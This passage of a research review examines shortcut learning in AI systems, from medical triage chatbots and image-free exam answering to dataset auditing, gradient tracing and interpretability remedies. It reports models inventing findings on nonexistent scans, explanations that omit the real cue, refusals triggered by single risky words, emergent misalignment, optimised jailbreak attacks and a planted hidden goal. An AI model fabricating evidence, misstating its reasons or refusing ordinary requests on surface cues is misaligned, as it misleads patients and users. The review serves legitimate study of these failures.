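The last column covers only the cases that clinicians had labelled, so it can be higher than the second. It shows how often a model told someone to stay at home although a clinician thought they needed more care. This is the study's closest measure of missed symptoms, but it does not show which symptom, if any, the model overlooked.

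The average change of about 7 points doesn't mean that 7% more patients were told to stay at home, because answers moved in both directions. Colourful language moved almost as many answers towards staying at home as away from it, and typing errors mostly moved them away. Gourabathina and colleagues describe the results as general brittleness, not as a reliable effect of any particular edit. This is still a problem for patients, because telling one person to come in unnecessarily doesn't help another who is wrongly told to stay at home.

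They also repeated the test with the randomness turned off and reported that 24% of recommendations changed. But their table gives the same 24% for the unedited messages, where the figure should be zero, so the result is hard to interpret.

The models' advice was generally worse for women. After most edits, advice on whether to visit a clinic changed more for women than for men, and the models more often wrongly stopped recommending a visit for women. With extra spaces, the models made about 7 percentage points more errors for women. Advice about managing at home often changed more for men, but the models wrongly told women to manage at home more often than they told men.

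The researchers also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. No model was right more than 60% of the time, yet the advice still differed between patients a model labelled female and those it labelled male. The models' advice may depend on the gender they infer, even when it is wrong, or they may have based their guesses on the illness. None of GPT-4's replies to the cancer patients it had labelled female advised urgent action, so the two groups may have differed in how ill they were.

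Some of the edits may also slightly change the clinical facts. "I think I've developed a rash" is less definite than "I've developed a rash". One Reddit question is about preventing strokes in someone who may have an irregular heartbeat, and a score doctors have long used for this counts being female as a risk factor. A model could be right to change a few of its answers after edits like these, but not after edits that only add capital letters or extra spaces.

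In a separate test, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, most of them from medical exam questions. The edits reduced accuracy by an average of 7.5 percentage points when the models read a written case and 7.6 when they questioned a simulated patient over several turns. These two drops are almost the same, although Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation makes the problem worse.

### Do people react to wording too?

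Doctors can also be swayed by how a patient writes, so comparing the models with people is useful. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave edited cases to 36 medical students and four models. They conclude that the models were more sensitive than the students to gender and style, but less sensitive to whether a case was presented as a summary written by a language model.

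The first conclusion is doubtful because the study used mutual information, which is how much knowing the answer to the original message reduces uncertainty about the answer to the edited one. A model that never recommends staying at home always gives the same answer, so its mutual information is zero even though the edits change nothing. The models in this study recommended staying at home in almost no cases, so they would have scored low even if the edits had no effect.

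Compared with the students, these models also erred towards too much care. The danger in the first study was the opposite, although three of the four models were the same. Models in the first study could write a full reply, while those in the second had to answer yes or no, which may explain part of the difference.

### Exam questions without the picture

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question came with at least one medical picture, which the models should have needed. Without the pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. A good doctor could answer some of these questions from the description of the patient, so answering correctly without the pictures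 isn't necessarily a fault.

The researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Many asked only "What is the diagnosis?" and gave five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers also reordered the options.

| Model | With picture | With picture, reordered | No picture | No picture, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
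| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 70.9% | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 70.3% | 37.1% | 33.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 64.0% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 55.4% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 46.9% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

GPT-4o had the lowest score without the picture because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want.

The table is only weak evidence that the models rely on the order of the options. After the options were reordered, GPT-5 got 10 fewer questions right when it had no picture, but 8 more right when it had one. Gu and colleagues suggest that the increase may be due to chance, and the decrease could be too.

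Replacing the wrong options with options from other questions gave a clearer result. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without the picture fell to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing. Its accuracy above that level had therefore come from the original set of options. The model might have learned that set and its answer from online text, or it might have used a pattern in how people write exam questions, such as their tendency to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. The test doesn't show which explanation is correct.

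In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture with one that matched a wrong option, so that option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They take this drop as a sign that the models rely on learned links between pictures and answers. However, a model that ignored the picture would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have used many of the new pictures. They acknowledge that some of the new pictures may also have been harder to diagnose.

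One error in this test is what most people would call a missed symptom. The original question included a picture of dermatomyositis, a disease that affects the skin and muscles. When the researchers replaced it with a picture of porphyria, a different disease, GPT-5 still answered "dermatomyositis".

### Findings from pictures that did not exist

A model can also invent a finding. In *Mirage*, a preprint from March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked models 200 questions about pictures without attaching the pictures. They tested 12 models, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions as if they had seen the picture. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the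 rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on a nonexistent brain scan, and GPT-5 reported normal findings on a nonexistent chest X-ray. If a real X-ray of a collapsed lung had failed to upload, the second error would have given the patient a false all-clear.

The rates may be slightly too high. GPT-5 judged the replies, and the researchers counted any reply that neither mentioned a missing picture nor expressed uncertainty, even if it described nothing visual. They also found that the ordinary chat versions of the models pointed out the missing picture more often than the versions for programmers, but not when the message included a claim that there was one attachment.

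Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without providing any images. It named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis. The request claimed that an image was attached, so the result applies best to failed uploads.

The researchers then tested four of the models on six benchmarks of picture and video questions. Without the pictures or videos, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The table shows results for three models on three of the benchmarks, listing accuracy without pictures before accuracy with them. MicroVQA is about microscope pictures, MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine, and MMMU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

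| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% → 61.5% | 43.9% → 65.5% | 47.9% → 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% → 63.5% | 49.2% → 65.9% | 49.6% → 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% → 68.8% | 37.9% → 77.8% | 44.6% → 81.0% |

Asadi and colleagues report that accuracy without pictures was always greater than the accuracy the pictures added. Their results for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this. On MedXpertQA-MM, for example, the model scored 37.9% without pictures, and the pictures added 39.9 percentage points.

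The 70% to 80% figure also includes lucky guesses. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so random guessing scores about 20%. GPT-5.1 kept 67% of its accuracy there without pictures, but only 53% if we subtract 20 points from both scores. VQA-RAD, one of the other collections, has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 75% with pictures would keep about two thirds of that score by guessing at random.

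Their strongest evidence comes from a small language model that cannot process pictures. They trained it on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it did better than all the larger models that had the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percentage points on average. It must have relied on cues in the wording of the questions and answers, a shortcut that would be useless for diagnosing a patient. This result does not show that GPT-5.1 uses the same cues.

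*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that models make up what a picture shows because their training never covers what to do when the picture is missing or wrong. Retraining ten base models to handle such cases lowered the rate of made-up answers from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models then refused some questions that came with the right picture.

### Results on newer models

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reworded clinical cases given to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and a DeepSeek model. Emotional wording lowered GPT-5's score on the study's index from 6.53 to 3.98, the largest drop of the four. In a test with contradictory information, GPT-5 was the only model to abandon a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases.

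But all four models still recognised urgent cases well, and changed only about 5% of their answers in that test. This is reassuring, because sending an urgent case home is the most dangerous of these errors. The best-known models in these studies date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published results of this kind for the leading models released in 2026.

### Sensitivity or a learned correlation

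A model can be sensitive to wording without having learned any link between that wording and an illness. For example, a typing error may split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, and almost any edit could change the answer in a borderline case. None of the results on patients' messages rules out these explanations.

A model's answers can change mostly in one direction even if the model hasn't learned a correlation. Suppose it tells 90 of 100 patients to see a doctor and the other 10 to stay at home, and an edit reverses 10% of its answers at random. On average, nine answers will switch to staying at home and one to seeing a doctor. This could be why the lower-case messages moved answers mostly towards staying at home.

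A better test would change the training data, as Murray and colleagues did when they studied why a model rejected true claims. Researchers could fine-tune three copies of one model on medical messages. Emotional wording would go with mild illness in the first copy's data, with serious illness in the second's, and with neither in the third's. They would then give all three copies the same new cases, each in a calm and an emotional version. If emotional wording moved the first copy towards "stay at home" and the second towards "see a doctor", the models must have learned the correlation in their training data. If it affected all three equally, the cause would be something else.

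No published study seems to have shown that a sentence template can make a model miss a symptom, but the same design could test this. Shaib and colleagues did not test clinical notes, and most of the edits to patients' messages did not change the grammar. A direct test would describe the same chest pain in two sentence patterns, one paired with minor complaints in the training data and the other with emergencies.

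Researchers can also change a model's internal activity without changing the text. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found where three open models represent a patient's gender, and changing the activity there altered predictions such as the patient's risk of depression. Unfamiliar tokens can't explain that result, because the words stayed the same. But depression is more common in women, so some use of gender in that prediction may be justified.

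## Searches for shortcuts in data and inside models

Someone could find the problem in the invented skin photographs by counting the rulers, without running a model. This contradicts one explanation for why shortcuts go unnoticed, which is that the fault is inside the model rather than in data that anyone could inspect.

However, experiments that vary the data and the model separately suggest that both affect a model's reliance on shortcuts. Murray and colleagues changed only the training data, and Ravuru and Srivastava changed only the model. In both cases, the models' reliance on cues changed. The model and its training determine which of the shortcuts available in the data it uses. Searching the data can therefore identify possible shortcuts, but confirming that a model uses one requires testing the model.

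### What ordinary checks miss

Someone who checks training examples one at a time will miss a correlation across them, but many shortcuts are easy to check for once somebody has named the cue. For example, people can count toxic comments that contain "gay", coding problems that contain "elucidate", or collapsed lungs with a chest drain without looking inside a model.

In all three cases the cue was visible in the data, but it was hard to know what to count. People looked for the cue only after a model had made mistakes.

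Subliminal learning is an exception, because neither people nor language models could reliably detect the teacher's trait by reading the numbers.

Testing a program on an independent dataset can help reveal shortcuts that a held-out test misses, since held-out data shares the correlations of the collection it came from. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* describes such a test for programs that predict whether two proteins interact. The researchers train and test a program on one dataset, then test it on another. A drop in accuracy suggests a bias but doesn't identify it, so they change the training data or the program to check each suspected cause. This check matters because accuracy can drop for reasons other than bias, as it can between hospitals.

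### Ranking the recorded attributes

The list of possible cues can be very long. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, and those words form about 392 million pairs, any of which could also be a cue. Photographs have no fixed list of possible cues to test.

One way to shorten the list of possible shortcuts is to start with the attributes a dataset already records for each example, such as the patient's age or the year of the picture. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called G-AUDIT, which gives each attribute two scores before anyone trains a diagnostic model.

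The first score, utility, is how much an attribute *A* reveals about the label *Y*:

utility = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Half of the invented skin photographs show cancer, so H(*Y*) is 1 bit. Knowing whether a photograph contains a ruler reduces that to 0.29 bits, so the ruler's utility is 0.71. Utility ranges from 0, for an attribute unrelated to the diagnosis, to 1, for one that always matches it. Drenkow and colleagues also correct the score for chance, because an attribute with many possible values can match a label by accident.

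The other score, detectability, is how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. The name of the clinic might predict cancer perfectly, but a model given only the picture can't use it unless pictures from different clinics look different. Drenkow and colleagues train a separate network to predict the attribute, and measure how much information its predictions carry about the true values. Each prediction comes from a network that was not trained on that picture.

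A network might also predict a ruler because it detects the cancer, which would make the ruler seem easier to detect than it is. To prevent this, the researchers train one network on the malignant lesions and another on the benign ones. They don't split the data this way when the input helps to cause the label, because the split could create misleading correlations. For example, suppose injuries and a certain disease are unrelated but can both kill. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had the disease.

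The table shows the scores for ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions. The task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Picture height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Picture width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

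The year and the picture's original dimensions had the highest scores, though few people would have thought of picture height as a possible cue for cancer. A network could recover the original height even after the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that the year and dimensions are proxies for the camera or the clinic.

An expert still has to interpret the scores. Age has some utility, but the risk of skin cancer rises with age, so a model that used age would not necessarily be using a shortcut. The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour did not predict the diagnosis in this collection, and a model could still be less accurate on some skin colours than on others.

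Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much harm a cue could do by planting an obvious mark in the pictures, varying how well it predicted the diagnosis, and training a model on each version. They then tested the models on pictures where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. AUC fell by about 0.2 when the mark was about as useful as the year or the picture height. In a balanced collection, a yes-or-no mark with a utility of 0.05 would match the diagnosis only about 63% of the time, so even a weak link can hurt performance. But the test is deliberately harsh, because a real cue would seldom be wrong every time.

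They also scored 5,201 passages from hospital records, where the task was to judge whether a doctor's wording stigmatised the patient. For two of the three kinds of wording, the clinical specialty predicted the label better than the patient's race or sex did. But specialty overlaps with race and sex. All of the gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that recognised the specialty could still treat groups differently.

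In 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a measurement was missing, such as a temperature nobody had entered. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model had learned a similar cue from blood tests doctors had not ordered.

*Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of G-AUDIT, detected nearly invisible marks planted in the pictures. But neither version can score a cue that nobody recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that G-AUDIT would have detected the chest drains automatically, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had to check the X-rays for drains, and G-AUDIT would have needed the same work first. G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time, so it would miss two that predict the label only in combination.

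A recorded attribute can sometimes help people find an unrecorded one. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a dataset of pictures from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and rulers often appeared in the cancer clinic's pictures. G-AUDIT could flag the clinic attribute as a risk, and someone who then compared pictures from the two clinics might notice the rulers.

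### Proposing cues automatically

A language model can help name cues in text. Ravuru and Srivastava have a model read small batches of training examples, without their labels, and suggest patterns. The model writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so a program can check the pattern on the whole dataset. The researchers keep a pattern only if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in another, which removes most chance matches.

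The next steps test a trained model. For the word "never", the researchers take the pairs that contain it but are not contradictions, and check whether the model labels too many of them as contradictions. They move on to the next test, which edits the cue out, only if it does. GPT-4o writes the edits, and another language model checks them.

A strong correlation does not always lead to a shortcut. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on that combination. In reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 word patterns the researchers tested, though all of them strongly predicted the rating. The researchers had expected this, because such words express the opinion the model is supposed to detect. The edits also had to preserve the opinion, so they may often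 have replaced one negative word with another.

The method did well on a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Ten patterns passed the statistical checks, and six of them contained words for groups of people. Those six covered six of the eight groups that human labellers had marked in the data, all but "male" and "female". A simpler search for the single words most closely linked to toxicity found only insults. Dixon and colleagues had needed a handwritten list to find the same kind of bias.

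The edits may be a weakness, because removing a word can change other things about a sentence. In a check of 100 edited examples, 94 still had the correct label. Every pattern must also be a line of code, which rules out many cues, including topic and style. The method could find the word "honestly", one of the shortcuts that Zhou and colleagues planted in reviews, but would probably miss another, the formal style.

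This makes a negative result hard to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In one part of it, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. They point out that this part might contain no simple cues, or only cues that their method can't express.

### Tracing harmful answers to training examples

Instead of looking for a pattern in the data, researchers can start from a harmful answer and look for the training examples that made it more likely. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, do this by comparing gradients. The gradient of an example describes how training on it would adjust the model's parameters. If *g*(*z*) is the gradient of a training example *z*, and *g*(*u*) is the gradient of an unsafe answer *u*, then the similarity score is in essence their inner product:

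score = *g*(*z*) · *g*(*u*)

A positive score means training on the example would push the model in broadly the same direction as training on the unsafe answer. To save computing time, the researchers compress the gradients and use only the last four blocks of the network.

They tested this on emergent misalignment, using two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They collected each model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, then scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code. AUC here is the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one.

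| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After, using the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The method linked the insecure code to the harmful answers fairly well in Mistral, but only slightly better than chance in Qwen. It would not have worked as a warning, because its results before fine-tuning were close to or below chance. The 0.247 result means the secure example got the higher score about 75% of the time, so an investigator who trusted the scores would have blamed the wrong data.

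The Mistral result has another possible explanation. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, so the scores may partly reflect which examples a model had already seen. Repeating the test on a model fine-tuned on the secure code would help separate the two explanations.

Their second experiment gives better evidence of cause because they changed the training data. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data by their similarity to a collection of unsafe answers, and removed the 20% that were most similar. They then fine-tuned three small models on the rest and attacked them by adding text that a program had optimised to make each model comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. For comparison, they also had a language model rate every example for safety and removed the 20% it rated least safe.

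| Model | All data | Worst-rated 20% removed | Highest-gradient 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Filtering by gradient also did better than removing a random 20%, so the scores must contain some information about safety. The scores came from a small Qwen model but still worked for models from other developers.

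The comparison with the safety ratings is less impressive than it looks. The ratings ran from 0 to 5, and the researchers broke ties at random. In seven of the data's subsets, including maths and coding exercises, the ratings filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples. Random tie-breaking would produce such even rates, and if it did, about three quarters of what the filter removed was chosen at random. When the researchers removed only 10% of the data, the two filters gave similar results for Llama, 35.0% with the ratings and 33.7% with the gradients.

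It is also unclear what the removed examples have in common. They more often contained failed attempts to run Python code (1.71 times the usual rate in one maths subset) and simple requests to write a function. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and do not claim they cause unsafe behaviour. The gradient filter also removed about 40% of two subsets about harmful requests, and one of the removed examples was a refusal, so some of the scores may reflect a shared topic.

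Removing nearly 188,000 examples at once shows that the group had an effect, but not which examples were responsible. The researchers suggest retraining after removing only the examples with Python errors, which would test one suspected cause directly.

### Errors made with confidence

A wrong answer is easier to catch if the model is unsure of it. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's uncertainty still helps catch errors that come from a spurious correlation. They invented 20,000 people, each with a name and six attributes such as birth city and employer, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. A number *ρ* controlled how well a surname predicted an attribute. With probability *ρ*, a person had the value assigned to their surname, and otherwise the value was random.

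The researchers then tried several ways to detect made-up answers. Most measured the model's uncertainty about its words, while another, a linear probe, checked the model's internal activity for signs of a false answer. Some methods worked well when *ρ* was 0, but most failed when it was 0.9. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as *ρ* rose. Models with 1 billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million.

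When *ρ* is 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right at least 90% of the time, so high confidence is justified even for a person absent from the model's training data. The model gives the same confident answer for people who don't fit the pattern, because nothing in the question identifies them as exceptions. Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that any method that generalises well will learn such correlations. A method that only memorises its examples makes unfamiliar cases easy to detect, but it can answer almost no new questions.

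The researchers looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models, using a set of factual questions. They couldn't control these models' training data, so they measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names appeared together more often, the models reported higher confidence and gave the same answer more consistently over ten attempts. For the questions with the most overlap, most of the detectors they ran on the two smaller models did little better than chance.

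This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people. Names often appear together because the fact that connects them is true, and a model should be more confident about those facts. For GPT-5, the researchers could measure only its stated confidence and the consistency of its answers.

Low confidence can still reveal some shortcuts. A model that uses both a shortcut and the intended feature will be less certain when they disagree. In the log-odds example, the model was far less sure about an alarming lesion when there was no ruler. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a model can differ in what they learn, so comparing several copies can also help, unless they have all learned the same shortcut.

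### The reasons that models give

Asking a language model to explain its answer may not reveal a shortcut, because the explanation can leave out the cue. GPT-5 reported normal findings for Asadi and colleagues' missing chest X-ray, and those findings can't have been the basis for its answer.

Kim and Kim's study of refusals suggests a similar gap between the reason a model gives and what causes its refusal. The model that refused the balloon question cited possible harm, but models trained on stock refusals often refused because of a single risky word.

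These cases show that a model's stated reason can be wrong, but not how often its explanation omits a cue that affected its answer. To measure that, researchers would have to edit the cue, confirm that the answer changes, and then check whether the cue appears in the model's written reasoning. The explanation alone would not be enough, since it can also include a cue that had no effect on the answer.

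Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model had no such gap, because its explanation was the calculation itself.

### Heatmaps and unknown cues

Researchers have long used tools that explain an image classifier's decisions from outside the model, such as the heatmaps that revealed the copyright tag in the horse pictures. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether these tools work when the user doesn't know what to look for.

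The researchers planted a cue in training pictures, which were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty. To test whether a model relied on a cue, the researchers added it to pictures that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as reliant if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class linked with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

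They then compared explanations of the two kinds of model. When a picture contained a visible cue such as the tag, and the user knew about the cue, heatmaps could show that the model relied on it. Heatmaps were less effective for the blurred background. Users who don't know about the tag might look only at pictures without it, and on those pictures none of the tools reliably distinguished a faulty model from a normal one. Heatmaps could also highlight a cue that the model did not rely on.

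The researchers also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and asked whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They had told only one of the two groups about possible spurious cues. No type of explanation helped the unwarned group detect the faulty models. The only type that helped the warned group was concept activation, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the model's answer, and it helped only when the cues were visible.

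The copyright tag fits these findings because it was visible and common enough that anyone looking through the heatmaps would often see it. The same researchers overlooked the padding in the aeroplane pictures.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some of these tools may be able to detect unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare different types of explanation on that task. Both studies are from 2022, so they can't establish how well newer methods work on language models.

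### Removing components from a model

Newer methods look at the model's internal activity in more detail. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits this activity into many components, some of which people can interpret. If **h** is the list of numbers that represents the activity at one word, the tool approximates it as

**h** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is the direction of one component, and each *f* is how active that component is. Most of the *f*s are zero for any given word. A person can then look at the texts that activate a component and try to work out what it represents.

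In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) present SHIFT, a method that traces which components affect a model's answer and lets a person remove those that seem irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a model that is meant to tell doctors from nurses but relies on the gender of the person described. A reviewer can find the components that respond to feminine pronouns and switch them off.

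SHIFT makes the reviewer's task easier because they only have to recognise gender in a list of components, whereas searching the data requires them to think of gender before counting it. A reviewer who had never thought of rulers might still notice a component that responded to them. Switching a component off also tests whether the model relies on it, which counting words in the data can't do.

But the reviewer can find only the components that the autoencoder has separated. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT on a task of identifying people's professions from short biographies, with gender again the spurious cue. An autoencoder specialised for the subject worked better than a general one because it identified components that the general one had left in its unexplained remainder. A cue could be hidden in that remainder, so finding no suspicious component does not prove that a model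 has no shortcut.

The researchers in that test selected the components with the largest effect on how well the classifier could predict gender, instead of relying on human judgement. This method is possible only when someone already knows that gender is the problem.

### Traces of fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can reveal what the training data were about without access to the data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested this on 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as learning false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice.

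The researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its original version the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated text, and averaged the difference in their internal activity over the first five tokens. They used a tool to translate this difference into likely words. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while it wrote, which made its answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

One of the models was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. The researchers recovered words from it that included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about "cat coffee". This is the best evidence here that a fault can be easier to find in a model than in its data, since people could not detect such a trait by reading the numbers. But it comes from a single model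 with one exaggerated preference.

To check that the clues were useful, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. GPT-5 could also question both versions of the model. It identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as an agent that could only ask questions, and did over 30 times better on specific details. The paper also cites earlier agents by Bricken and colleagues (2025), which uncovered a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a language model.

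The conditions were favourable because each model's fine-tuning data had a single theme. The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed in ordinary text from the earlier stage of training. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic substitutes for models with broader training. The method also needs a copy of the original model, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

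A shortcut may also be harder to find this way than a preference for cats, because the comparison reveals what the fine-tuning examples have in common, while a shortcut depends on how they differ. In the ruler example, all the pictures show skin, and the shortcut comes from which of them contain a ruler. The comparison might reveal that a model was trained on skin lesions, but not that it used the ruler to tell them apart.

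## Trials of remedies

If a correlation in the training data causes a model's errors, removing the correlation should remove the errors. A remedy can therefore also test the cause, as long as it changes nothing else. Kim and Kim ran this kind of test by removing stock refusals, and Klerings and colleagues did so by using more varied safety data. Marks and colleagues instead removed components of the model and left its data unchanged. The ruler example shows a successful repair and why a team might reject it.

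### A correct repair that looks like a loss

Reweighting means counting some training examples more than others. In the invented skin photographs, the ruler becomes independent of the diagnosis if the four groups (cancers and moles, each with and without a ruler) count equally in total. Each picture of a cancer without a ruler or a mole with one then counts as 10 pictures, and every other picture counts as about half.

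In the log-odds formula, the weight on the ruler falls from 2.94 to 0, while the weight on the lesion's appearance stays at 2.20. The model now uses only the appearance, which is right 90% of the time.

| Group | Pictures | Weight of each | Weighted total | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, ruler | 475 | 0.53 | 250 | 100% | 90% |
| Cancer, no ruler | 25 | 10 | 250 | 0% | 90% |
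| Mole, ruler | 25 | 10 | 250 | 0% | 90% |
| Mole, no ruler | 475 | 0.53 | 250 | 100% | 90% |
| All, in original proportions | 1,000 | | | 95% | 90% |

On 1,000 held-out pictures from the same collection, the old model is right 95% of the time and the repaired one 90%. The old model got the extra five points by relying on the ruler. It fails in clinics where doctors place rulers at random or use none, while the repaired model is still right 90% of the time there. A team that tested the models only on the original collection would wrongly conclude that the repair had made the model worse.

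Reweighting also puts half of the total weight on 50 pictures, so the model can easily learn their peculiarities. The 1,000 weighted pictures have an effective sample size of 190 by a common formula, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*².

Reweighting by ruler also does not fully isolate the cause of the errors. If rulers usually appeared in pictures from one camera, reweighting would weaken the link between that camera and cancer too, and the errors might disappear for that reason instead.

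### Minimising the worst group's error

Rebalancing is the oldest of the main remedies. Researchers reweight the examples, draw equally often from each group during training, or discard examples until the groups are the same size. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compared drawing equally from each group with a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest error.

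Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average error over all *n* examples:

min over θ of (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

Here ℓ is the error on one example, with input *xᵢ* and label *yᵢ*. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, averages the error within each group *g* and minimises the largest of these averages:

min over θ of max over *g* of (1/*n_g*) Σ_{*i* in *g*} ℓ(θ; *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

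The program keeps a weight for each group. When it draws an example, it raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the error, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. A group with many errors therefore gains influence until the network improves on it.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI. The groups that break the pattern are small in all three. In Waterbirds, for example, only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land.

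Group DRO at first did little for two of the three datasets. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% under both ordinary training and group DRO, and on MNLI it rose only from 65.7% to 66.4%. The networks had learned nearly every training example in every group, including the exceptions, so the worst group's training error was already close to zero and could hardly be reduced further. Sagawa and colleagues then kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large weights or by stopping training early. With a strong penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% on CelebA's worst group. The penalty did not help on its own, since ordinary training with it reached only 37.8%.

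The table compares the three methods after the researchers had tuned each one. Each cell gives average accuracy first, then worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Drawing equally from groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0%, 63.7% | 95.1%, 88.0% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9%, 47.8% | 92.9%, 83.3% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
| MNLI | 82.8%, 66.4% | 81.2%, 64.8% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

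Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. The ruler calculation predicts this trade-off.

The MNLI results also show why a failed repair is weak evidence about cause. Sampling equally from the groups slightly lowered the worst group's score, so someone who had tried only that might have decided that words like "never" were not to blame. But group DRO, using the same groups, raised that score by 11 points. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that equal sampling put too much emphasis on the rarest group. They also prove that for convex problems, where training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, some choice of weights is as good as group DRO. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so such weights may not exist for it.

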